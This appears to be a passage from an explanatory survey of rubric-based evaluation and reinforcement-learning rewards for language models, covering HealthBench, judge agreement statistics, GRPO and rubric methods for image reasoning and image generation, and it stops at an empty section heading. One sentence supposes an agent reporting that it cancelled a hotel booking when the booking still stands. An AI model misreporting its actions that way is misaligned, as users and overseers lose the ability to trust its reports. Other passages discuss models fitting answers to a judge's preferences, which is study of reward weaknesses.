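# Rubric-based evaluation and reward for images, agents and professional work

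## What is a rubric, and how does it score and reward a written answer?

A rubric is an explicit set of criteria for scoring a piece of work. The idea comes from education. Before marking essays, a teacher writes down what a good one must contain and how many points each element earns, so that a colleague using the same rubric should give similar grades. Researchers who build and test large language models adopted rubrics because people now ask these models for text that has no answer key, such as advice to a worried parent or a summary of a contract. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but it cannot check in the same way whether medical advice is complete and safe. A rubric breaks that question into smaller ones, which a judge, usually a second language model, answers one by one.

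Researchers use rubric scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them. They refined the method on written answers to questions, and since 2025 they have applied it to images, video and sound, to agents (models that act in software on a user's behalf), and to professional work in fields such as medicine, law and banking. All these uses share a list of criteria, a weight for each, a verdict on each, and a rule for adding up the verdicts.

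### Forms of rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. Suppose someone asks how to treat a cold. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives the answer one overall grade, say 7 out of 10. With an analytic rubric, the judge grades separate dimensions, perhaps 8 for accuracy, 4 for completeness and 9 for clarity. With an atomic rubric, the judge decides whether each of several single statements, such as "says that antibiotics do not work against a cold virus", is true of the answer.

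Chen and colleagues treat the single overall grade more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a type of rubric. A score of 7 doesn't show a developer what was missing, and the judge's habits can strongly influence it. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists several habits that researchers have found in language-model judges, which tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and may give the same few grades repeatedly. A yes/no question about one stated fact reduces the influence of such habits but doesn't eliminate it. From here on, "rubric" means a list of yes/no criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet, unless the text says otherwise.

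Most rubrics also give each criterion a weight, a number for how much it matters. A negative weight marks something the answer should not contain, so meeting that criterion means the answer has the fault. Some criteria, called implicit criteria, cover things the user didn't ask for but would expect. For example, a doctor who asks how to manage a bleeding patient does not ask whether to call for help, but any colleague would want the answer to mention it.

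*The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, distinguishes rubrics from judges, reward models and verifiable rewards. The rubric is the standard, and the judge is whoever applies it. A reward model is a network that outputs a score directly. Its criteria for quality are implicit in its parameters, so nobody can read or edit them. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check against a known answer or a set of tests. A judge can also work without a rubric, and developers can use rubrics to train a reward model.

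### The score

The rubric score is the sum of weights times verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

S = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. An invented rubric for the earlier question about the cold has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics do not work against a cold virus | +5 | met | +5 |
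| Names the symptoms that call for a doctor | +3 | unmet | 0 |
| Suggests rest and fluids | +2 | met | +2 |
| Recommends a painkiller dose above the daily maximum | −4 | met | −4 |

The points add up to 3 and the positive weights add up to 10, so the score is 3/10, or 0.3. Without the dosing error, the same answer would score 0.7.

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so that the best possible answer, which earns all of them and commits none of the faults, scores exactly 1. Liu and colleagues give a simpler version that divides by the sum of all the weights, which works well as long as every weight is positive. With the −4 in the list, though, the denominator would fall from 10 to 6, and a perfect answer would score 1.67.

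At the other end the sum can fall below zero, so many implementations cut the result off at 0. An example comes from Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, who tested a medical assistant that their own company sells. A doctor writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the blood pressure keeps dropping. The rubric has four criteria:

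- tells the user within the first sentence or two to call for help (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions giving fluids (+7)
- gives specific doses for the clotting factor (+8)

The assistant's answer mentioned fluids and named no doses, but it never told the doctor to call anyone. It lost 10 points and earned 7, for a total of −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which the cut-off raises to 0. If the answer had opened by telling the doctor to call for help and was otherwise unchanged, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The omission counts twice, once as a missing merit and once as a fault, so one sentence determines most of the score, which is evidently what whoever set the weights intended.

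### HealthBench

That example follows the format of HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in May 2025 and the standard example of rubrics for written answers. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the tested model must answer. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) counts 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote each criterion for a specific conversation and, as the health-industry outlet HLTH (2025) reported from OpenAI's announcement, weighted it by how important they judged it to be.

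Criterion weights run from −10 to +10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one criterion worth +7, for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one worth −8, for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the large part of HealthBench used in the paper, about 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid.

Each criterion also carries a label for one of five aspects of the answer: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication, and following instructions. Researchers can use these labels to score each aspect separately. Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on accuracy and only 21.6% on completeness, so they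 lost a larger share of the points for omissions than for errors. Where physicians had written a negative criterion for a particular false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained that claim.

The conversations are the weaker part of the design. Liu and Liu point out that most are synthetic and that 85% are in English. They are also short, so the test does not cover care that lasts for weeks or passes from one specialist to another.

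In the first HealthBench results, OpenAI's o3 led with 0.60, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 at 0.52, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had reached 0.32. OpenAI also had physicians write answers. In its September 2024 tests, doctors could still improve on the models' answers, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on their own than the physicians. OpenAI warned against reading much into this, since doctors do not normally write chat replies. HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations, left more room for improvement. Ravichandran and colleagues give a score of 0.46 for GPT-5, which came out later in 2025. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still listed HealthBench among the company's health tests, alongside the newer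 HealthBench Professional.

### Do the judge and the physicians agree?

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, applies them. The scores are therefore useful only if the model's verdicts resemble those physicians would give. To check this, OpenAI had physicians mark a sample of answers against the criteria and compared their verdicts with the model's. Two statistics recur in such comparisons.

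F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the physician's verdicts taken as the truth. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Cohen's kappa takes the share of cases in which two raters agree, subtracts the share in which they would agree by chance, and divides the result by one minus that chance share. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

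Kappa and macro-F1 are useful because raw agreement can be high even when a judge gives the same verdict every time. Suppose a physician marks 90 of 100 criteria as met, and the judge answers "met" for all 100. The two agree in 90% of cases, but kappa is 0. F1 for the verdict "met" is still 0.95, so HealthBench uses macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". This judge's F1 for "unmet" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Two later medical tests, *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), also use macro-F1 because one of the two verdicts is usually much rarer than the other. Kappa can be much lower than the percentage of agreement. When Agnoli and colleagues checked a program that rates the credibility of web pages against human coders, the two agreed on 84% of 174 judgements, but kappa was 0.68, which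 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physician-graded examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, compared with 0.681 among the physicians.

This result favors GPT-4.1 as a judge, but it also shows that physicians' verdicts are an imperfect standard. Two doctors who apply the same written criterion to the same answer differ fairly often, and the comparison cannot settle who is right. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the cases have exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements are one-to-one ties. The physicians' verdicts in that analysis also cover only 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general and recur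 across many conversations. The result is therefore only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and training then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, had worked well for mathematics and code by 2025. A rubric score is also a number between 0 and 1, so it can be used as the reward, and is then called a rubric reward. A verifiable reward is the smallest possible rubric reward, with a single criterion of weight 1.

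In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in medicine and science. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field, each with a reference answer, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to turn the answers into rubrics. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but safe practice is to start with about 150. The rubric gives the highest weight to using the formula correctly and to recommending about 150, and slightly less to explaining why a partial correction is safer. A judge with this rubric only has to find the right statements in the text and doesn't need to know how to treat acidosis, which is why the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini could serve as judge.

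The team compared several ways of producing the reward. In the explicit variant, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds up the verdicts, weighting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. In the implicit variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 1. One baseline had the judge rate the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and another gave the judge the reference answer for comparison. All variants started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards.

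The implicit variant did best. Gunjal and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, reported gains over the rubric-free rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 0.20 to about 0.26. Generic criteria applied to every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

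A further experiment used training questions from HealthBench itself and held back 1,000 conversations for testing. Training with the rubric-free rating led to a score of 23.9%, and training with the reference-answer rating led to 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers led to 35.9%, and the physicians' own rubrics to 34.8%. When a model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%, hardly higher than with the reference-answer rating. Much of a rubric's value therefore seems to lie in the expert knowledge it carries, though model-written rubrics have other flaws as well.

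The best variant does not use the weighted formula, so the study does not prove that adding up weighted verdicts is the right way to use rubrics. Weights also made little difference in a separate test, where removing the importance labels moved the score from 37.2% to 38.8% and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain there may come from fitting answers to what that model scores highly. This is less likely to explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

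### GRPO on four answers

To turn rewards into training, Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, 16 in their case, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then measures each answer against its own group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i and Aᵢ its advantage. Training makes the wording of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, suppose the first answer is the cold advice, with its score of 0.3, and three other attempts score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.216.

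| Answer | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.39 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.46 |

Training strongly reinforces answer 3 and makes answer 1 less likely. Answer 2 has no direct effect because its score of 0.5 is average for the group, although the same score might be excellent for a harder question.

If all the answers in a group meet the same criteria, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question, so a rubric needs criteria on which the model's attempts differ. The cut-off at zero can hide such differences, because an answer at −0.12 and a more harmful one at −0.40 both enter as 0. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, small differences count as much as large ones. Four answers at 0.49, 0.50, 0.515 and 0.495 would get exactly the advantages in the table. When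 scores are that close, a judge's mistake on one minor criterion can determine which answer training reinforces.

The denominator, however, matters less than it might seem. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and divide by the sum of all the weights. This way, the fourth criterion of the cold rubric becomes "keeps painkiller doses within the daily maximum", with a weight of +4. Answer 1 fails it and scores 7 out of 14, or 0.5 instead of 0.3. This changes the published grade, but it doesn't change the advantages, provided no score has hit the cut-off. Every answer to the question gains the same 4 points and every total is divided by the same 14, so the differences between scores stay in proportion.

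### What written answers make easy

This process works smoothly because a written answer normally meets three conditions. First, the judge sees the whole output. A reply about a cold easily fits into a single prompt, whereas a judge of a long video may get only a sample of its frames, and an agent's run can stretch over hundreds of steps. Second, the output is in a medium that the judge reads well. A language model can find a dosage in a paragraph far more dependably than it can count the fingers in a generated picture or hear that a voice sounds bored. Third, the answer changes nothing outside the text, so the judge only has to grade the text. An agent, by contrast, can report clearly and politely that it has cancelled a hotel booking when the booking still stands, and the judge would have to check the hotel's records to find out.

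## How are criteria used when a question includes an image?

Many language models now accept images and can read a chart, solve a geometry problem from its figure or answer a question about a photograph. The judge can read all of the model's output, which is still text, but checking a sentence such as "the second bar stands at 40" requires the picture. Developers have mostly avoided this difficulty by rewarding only the final answer, which a program can compare with an answer key. A model then earns the full reward for a matching answer even if it misread the picture.

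### A right answer from a misread chart

Suppose a bar chart shows 40 thousand visits to a library in 2022 and 60 thousand in 2024, and the question is how much visits rose. A model reads the 2022 bar as 30 thousand and the 2024 bar as 50 thousand, and answers that visits rose by 20 thousand. Both readings are 10 thousand too low, but the errors cancel out, so the answer is correct. In a second attempt, the model reads both bars correctly but subtracts incorrectly and answers 30 thousand.

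| Criterion (equal weights) | Lucky attempt | Attempt with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the 2022 bar as 40 thousand | unmet | met |
| Reads the 2024 bar as 60 thousand | unmet | met |
| Compares the two years the question asks about | met | met |
| Subtracts its two figures correctly | met | unmet |
| Gives the result of its subtraction as the answer | met | met |
| **Rubric score** | **0.6** | **0.8** |
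| **Answer reward** | **1** | **0** |
| **Average of the two** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

The lucky attempt still earns twice as much as the one that read the chart properly. But the rubric does distinguish between correct answers, which the answer reward alone would score equally. An attempt with correct readings and a correct answer scores 1.0, while the lucky one scores 0.8. GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so it can learn from this difference.

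A judge can apply the first criterion without seeing the chart because it includes the number 40, provided its writer read the chart correctly. The judge does need to see the chart to apply a criterion such as "every figure cited appears in the chart", which doesn't state the figures.

### Criteria from steps that correct solutions share

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example of the same kind. A drawing shows a telescopic door made of rhombuses with sides of 0.4, and the question is how many rhombuses there are if the door is 8.0 wide. One solution divides 8.0 by 0.4 to get 20, halves this to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then gives 20 as the answer. Another solution just divides 8.0 by 0.4 and answers 20. Both receive the full reward for the final answer.

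Their method, first published as AutoRubric-R1V, takes its criteria from the model's own work:

1. The model, after a short period of ordinary training, writes eight solutions to each question, and a program discards those with a wrong answer.
2. If more than three remain, a text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compares them and lists the correct steps they have in common. Steps that appear in only one or two solutions drop out as probably unnecessary or wrong.
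3. During training, a smaller text-only model, gpt-oss-20b, checks each new solution against the list. The rubric reward is the share of steps it finds.

The total reward is a weighted average:

r = λ · r_answer + (1 − λ) · r_rubric

The judge receives the question, the solution and the list of criteria, but not the image. The list already contains the necessary numbers and equations. The procedure produced rubrics for 26,144 of 38,870 training questions, with about 3.5 criteria each. The remaining third had too few correct solutions or no reliable common steps, so the answer reward is still the only one for most of the questions that are hardest for the model.

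Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and tested it on five benchmarks. Three contain mathematics problems with figures (MathVista, MATH-Vision and WeMath), and the other two, MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro, cover many academic subjects. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 55.3%. Training with the answer reward alone reached 53.8%, so most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning itself.

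The rubric made a larger difference to what Jia and colleagues call strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is right and agrees with the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Strict accuracy was 47.1% with the answer reward alone, 49.4% with a judge that gave each solution one overall score without criteria, and 53.2% with the full method. In samples taken during training, the reasoning contradicted the answer in more than 20% of solutions from the model trained with only the answer reward, and that share kept rising. With the rubric reward, it stayed around 10%, but each training step took about 40% longer.

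Strict accuracy measures consistency, however, and the lucky library answer would pass, because its reasoning and its answer both say 20 thousand.

### Criteria about what the picture shows

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a separate kind of criterion for visual faithfulness, which means that the image supports what the answer claims about objects, counts, positions, printed text or chart values. The other two kinds are reasoning consistency, which means that the conclusions follow from what the model observed, and instruction following.

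Tian and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the criteria. Gemini received the image, the question and a reference answer, and split the reference answer into single statements that a judge could check, each with a weight. This produced about seven criteria for each of 50,248 questions about charts, documents, diagrams and photographs. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, can process images, but during training it received only the criterion and the answer from the model being trained. Tian and colleagues chose self-contained criteria so that the judge wouldn't need anything else.

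They too take a weighted average of answer reward and rubric reward, but some criteria describe pitfalls, such as a likely misreading. An answer that makes one of these mistakes loses both its answer reward and its credit for the other criteria. If the library rubric listed "takes the 2022 bar for 30 thousand" as a pitfall, the lucky attempt's reward would drop from 0.8 to 0.

The method also changes which words the reward affects. In ordinary GRPO, every word of an answer gets the same advantage. In this method, the judge quotes the sentence that its verdict is based on, and the advantage for that criterion applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence. A verdict on a misread bar therefore affects the misreading and the text before it, but not the later subtraction. The method finds the quoted sentence in the answer by approximate matching, and if it finds no match, the advantage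 applies to the whole answer.

Tian and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, which they first trained on 874,000 worked examples. They report results on two groups of benchmarks, one covering general and academic questions and the other covering visual mathematics, charts and logic.

| Training | General and academic | Mathematics, charts and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.6 | 58.6 |
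| After worked examples | 64.9 | 58.5 |
| Plus answer reward | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Plus answer and rubric reward | 68.0 | 62.5 |

The rubric adds 1.8 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second. Both versions used the same questions and starting point, though different batch sizes, so the comparison is close to like for like. But the worked examples had lowered the first group's average by 2.7 points, so the final model is only 0.4 points ahead of the publicly available one. The rubric matters more than the placement of credit, as the team showed by removing one part of the method. With a single combined reward for the whole answer, the first group's average was already 67.7.

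### Agreement with a reference chain

*Genesis* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's reasoning with a worked solution. To create training questions, an image generator edits a photograph so that the answer to its question changes, for instance by removing one of the objects to be counted. It then produces variants with different lighting, backgrounds or viewpoints. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the picture and the correct answer and writes a short chain of reasoning for each variant.

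The rubric has the same three dimensions for every question, and each gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes/no verdict:

- logical validity: whether each step follows from the ones before it
- completeness: how much of the reference chain the answer covers
- process consistency: whether neighbouring steps contradict each other or go in circles

To score completeness, an algorithm pairs the steps of the reference with steps of the answer, in order, to maximize their total similarity in meaning. An unpaired reference step counts as 0, and the score is the average over all reference steps. If an answer matches three of four steps with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, it scores 2.6/4, or 0.65. A valid solution that uses different steps scores poorly on this dimension. Steps with wrong numbers may also score too high, because "the 2022 bar stands at 30" and "the 2022 bar stands at 40"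 differ only in the number.

The judge is Qwen3-32B, a text model, so it has no access to the picture. The total reward is a weighted sum that gives the most weight to the answer, less to the rubric and the least to correct formatting.

Training with the rubric raised the 32B version's score on MMMU-Pro to 66.5%, from 47.9% for the Qwen3-VL model it started from. Training on the same pictures with only the answer reward raised it to 66.4%, so almost all of the gain comes from the data and reinforcement learning. Across seven benchmarks, the rubric added between 0 and 2.2 points, with the largest gain on the logic puzzles of LogicVista.

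### A judge that looks at the picture

In *RuCL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge gets the image, the question, the correct answer and the model's solution. The same general criteria apply to every question, so nobody has to write a rubric for each one. Generic criteria had done worse than specific ones in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with written answers. To compensate, *RuCL* chooses its criteria based on evidence and changes their weights during training.

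Gemini 3 Pro proposed 20 criteria. The team had the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 2,000 questions, and a judge recorded whether each criterion applied and whether the answer met it. Only six criteria applied to at least 99% of the questions, not counting the correctness of the final answer, which a program checks separately. The team kept those six and sorted them by how often the model already met them.

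| Criterion | Met before training | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Focuses on the part of the picture the question is about | 99.4% | easy |
| Describes only what the picture shows | 98.3% | easy |
| Gives an answer that follows from its reasoning | 91.7% | easy |
| Answers the question asked | 86.1% | easy |
| Reasons without gaps or contradictions | 69.4% | hard |
| Bases its inferences on specific visual evidence | 68.6% | hard |

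At first only the easy tier counts. Once the average score on it has stayed at 0.9 or above for 20 training steps, the weight moves gradually to the hard tier:

r_rubric = (1 − λ) · easy + λ · hard

In this formula, λ rises from 0 to 1, so the easy criteria have no weight by the end. Chen and colleagues reason that hard criteria give a noisy signal early on because few attempts meet them. The total reward is 0.7 times the answer reward plus 0.3 times the rubric reward.

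One of their cases shows how much effect these weights can have. Triangle ABC has a right angle at C, and the bisector of angle A meets BC at D, with BD:DC = 3:2. The distance from D to AB is 8, and the task is to find BC. Every point on an angle bisector is equally far from both sides, so CD is also 8, BD is 12 and BC is 20. The model's solution confuses the area of a smaller triangle with that of the whole, sets an unrelated height to 8, arrives at BC = 3AC/2 without knowing AC, and then gives 20 as the answer.

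The judge failed the lucky solution on both hard criteria and on whether the answer followed from the reasoning. This solution would earn 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.925, early in training and 0.7 at the end. A sound solution earns 1.0, and a solution with a wrong answer earns at most 0.3, however good its reasoning. RuCL therefore discourages the lucky solution only when the same group contains better ones, and reinforces it if all the other attempts are wrong.

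Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 60.1%, compared with 57.1% with the answer reward alone. The reported average was 57.6% when all six criteria had equal weight throughout, which would mean that most of the benefit comes from changing the weights. But that figure is doubtful, because the team gives an equal-weight average of 59.3% on three of the benchmarks, while the three scores it lists average 60.9%. If the mistake carried over to the seven-benchmark average, that average should be about 58.2%, hardly below the 58.4% from shifting the weights linearly.

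Another result is a reason for caution about differences of this size. When the answer reward had a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the WeMath score fell from 71.5% to 53.8%, below the untrained model's 58.5%. Giving correct answers more weight in the reward shouldn't make a model worse at producing them, so part of such differences may come from chance in individual training runs.

### Better seeing or better reasoning?

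AutoRubric and RuCL can be roughly compared because both trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same collection of questions and tested it on four of the same benchmarks. Across those four, AutoRubric improved on the untrained model by an average of 6.9 points and RuCL by 6.8. Question-specific criteria with a small text-only judge thus did about as well as general criteria with a very large judge that takes the image as input. The next table shows how much of each method's gain comes from the rubric.

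| Method | Origin of the criteria | Judge sees the image | Gain over answer reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric, Jia and colleagues | steps shared by correct solutions | no | 1.5 points (6.2 in strict accuracy) |
| V-Rubrics, Tian and colleagues | Gemini, from image and reference answer | no | 1.8 and 0.5 points |
| *Genesis*, 32B | three fixed dimensions and a reference chain | no | 0 to 2.2 points |
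| RuCL, Chen and colleagues | general list, filtered by tests | yes | 2.9 points |

The benchmarks score final answers, so they don't directly show whether training improved a model's perception of images or its reasoning. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that it improved reasoning. The largest effect in the table, 6.2 points in strict accuracy, concerns agreement between reasoning and answer. In RuCL's test before training, the judge found the descriptions faithful to the picture in 98.3% of the solutions, although only 47.9% had the right answer. If those verdicts are correct, the model had little room to improve its perception, at least as the criterion defines it.

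*Genesis* tests more directly whether a model uses what is in the image. Its UNREAL benchmark has 600 questions about realistic pictures that contradict common sense, so a model that relies on what is usually true will answer wrongly. Training raised scores by only 1.4 to 1.6 points, to 25.7% for the 32B model. That model's score also fell by 0.4 points on HallusionBench, which tests whether models invent visual details.

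The best evidence on the other side comes from a test of counting objects in computer-made scenes, where RuCL scored 85.5% and the answer reward alone led to 76.0%. Tian and colleagues' results are mixed even when the model has to read the whole question from the picture. Compared with the answer reward alone, their rubric raised the score on that version of MMMU-Pro by 2.6 points and lowered the score on that version of MathVerse, a geometry test, by 2.8. Their main comparison adds visual faithfulness and the other two kinds of criteria at once, so it can't show what faithfulness contributes by itself.

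The choice of criteria may partly explain why the model's visual perception improved so little. RuCL's filter removed the proposed criteria on counting, colour and shape, position, and reading printed text because each applies to only some of the questions. The only perception criterion left was a general requirement to describe only what the picture shows, which the model already met almost every time. Criteria written for a single question, such as one that checks the value of a particular bar in a chart, don't have this problem.

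### When the judge or the author of the criteria misreads the picture

If the judge doesn't see the image, a misreading can enter the grading only when someone writes the criteria, but it then affects every attempt at that question. Suppose the library rubric gave the 2022 bar as 45 thousand. The careful solution would fail the first criterion and score 0.8 on the rubric, no better than a solution that read 45 and 65. Tian and colleagues warn that mistakes in turning visual evidence into text pass directly into the reward. Their veto increases the risk, because if the rubric wrongly lists a correct reading as a pitfall, a correct answer would lose its whole reward.

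AutoRubric has some protection against misread images, because it takes steps only from solutions that reached the right answer and keeps the steps that several of them share. But the model that compares the solutions can't see the image either, so if most of them misread it in the same way and still reach the right answer, the misreading can become a criterion.

A judge that looks at the picture can correct a solution that no written criterion anticipated, but it can also make a new mistake each time. Some of these mistakes average out over many attempts, but those the judge shares with the model being trained do not, because the judge approves the misreadings that the model tends to produce. This may be happening in RuCL, where the judge and the trained model both belong to the Qwen family, and it would be a less flattering explanation for the 98.3%.

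Written criteria are easier to check than the verdicts of a judge that sees the image. A person can compare a criterion such as "reads the 2022 bar as 40 thousand" with the chart once, before training starts, whereas the judge gives new verdicts on every attempt. Jia and colleagues had two graduate students rate 100 of their rubrics for relevance and correctness, and the average was 4.18 out of 5. The two raters differed by 0.82 points on average. The team calls this strong agreement, but it is a large difference on a five-point scale.

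## How are criteria written for generated images?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Because the prompt is text, the criteria can be written without looking at any image, but the judge has to look at every picture it grades. With a question about a chart, by contrast, whoever writes the criteria has to read the image correctly, and a text-only judge can often apply them.

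### Turning a prompt into checks

Suppose a bakery gives an image model the prompt "three round loaves on a blue shelf, with a sign above them that reads FRESH BREAD", and the rubric has six criteria of equal weight. The model produces three candidates. In image A the sign reads "FRESH BRAED", image B has four loaves, and image C has no sign.

| Criterion | Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
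| Shows loaves of bread on a shelf | object | met | met | met |
| Shows exactly three loaves | count | met | unmet | met |
| The shelf is blue | attribute | met | met | met |
| A sign hangs above the loaves | position | met | met | unmet |
| The sign legibly reads "FRESH BREAD" | text | unmet | met | unmet |
| Nothing is deformed or physically impossible | realism | met | met | met |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0.67** |

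A and B score the same, although the bakery could probably use the picture with an extra loaf but not the one with the misspelled sign. C loses two points for the missing sign because two criteria depend on it. The rubric also has no criterion for the shape of the loaves, so square ones would pass.

Developers usually have the criteria written before the model produces any images, and the judge applies the same list to every candidate. This makes the scores comparable, as GRPO requires, and takes less work than writing a new list for each image. It also keeps the standard independent of the results. Someone who had already seen an image with four loaves might settle for "shows several loaves". But nobody can foresee every fault. If a baker with three hands appeared in the image, only the general realism criterion would cover it.

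*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the criteria. The model's instructions list eight categories: text in the image, object counts, attributes, actions, positions, scene coherence, aesthetic quality and style. The model should skip most of these if they don't apply to the prompt. In one example, a white cat plays soccer with a brown dog in a striped sweater. The criteria include exactly one white cat and navy and white stripes on the sweater, as well as implicit requirements such as a background that suits a soccer game and a sharp picture with realistic lighting.

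### Benchmarks with criteria for images

*UEval* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer a question with both a picture and text. It has 1,000 questions and 10,417 criteria, about half for the images and half for the text. Some questions, such as why people can stand on the Statue of Liberty, have a definite answer. Others ask for an illustrated guide, for example to drawing a cartoon cat.

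The team collected a reference picture and text for each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from them. One annotator then checked the question, the reference answer and the criteria, and other members of the team reviewed them independently. The team kept only criteria that every reviewer considered clear and suitable, merged duplicates, and added missing requirements, such as correct spelling of any text in the picture.

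A reference picture helps when the question doesn't say what a good picture would contain, but it can make the criteria too narrow. One criterion for the Statue of Liberty question requires the picture to show the statue's face and crown clearly. A view from inside the crown would fail this criterion, although the team elsewhere treats such a view as the more accurate answer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also serves as the judge. GPT-5-Thinking scored highest overall, with 66.4 out of 100, and the best open model, Emu3.5, scored 49.1. Images scored much lower than text, with GPT-5-Thinking getting 83.8 for its text and 49.1 for its images. These models are from 2025, so the scores don't describe the current state of the art. The reference images scored only 87.8, even though the criteria came from them. Li and colleagues think the judge has trouble with answers that contain several images.

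TechImage-Bench, a benchmark for technical images, has 44,131 yes/no checks, more than four times as many as UEval.

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) covers text, images, audio, video and documents with 893 prompts and 7,165 criteria. People at an outside company wrote the criteria, and each criterion applies to only one medium. If a prompt calls for a picture and a text, the judge grades each without seeing the other. Scores are averaged within each medium and then across the media, with a missing medium scoring 0, so a picture with three criteria counts as much as a text with twelve.

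The guidelines for writing these criteria address several of the bakery rubric's problems. Each criterion should cover one fact, and no two should give credit for the same thing. Each should also contain the answer so the judge doesn't have to supply it. "Identifies the breed of the dog" is therefore a bad criterion, and "identifies the dog as an Australian Shepherd or Miniature American Shepherd" is a good one.

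Patel and colleagues could hardly use the criteria in their main test because the five models rarely returned anything but text. In a second experiment, they gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video. A Gemini model judged the outputs using the criteria, while human annotators marked each output as correct or incorrect without seeing the criteria. The judge and the annotators agreed on 70.8% of the 1,499 outputs and on 66.5% of the images. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 overall and 0.28 for images.

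In UEval, by contrast, the judge and human annotators agreed on about 90% of the criteria. UEval's annotators applied the same criteria as the judge, so this figure measures how reliably the judge applies them. The annotators of Patel and colleagues decided for themselves whether an output was correct, so their agreement with the judge also depends on whether the criteria capture what makes a picture right. That figure also compares verdicts on whole outputs, and the judge's verdict counted as "correct" only if the output fully met every criterion. Lowering that threshold to a score of 0.8 raised overall agreement only to 73.2%, so the strict threshold explains little of the gap.

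### When a caption contradicts its picture

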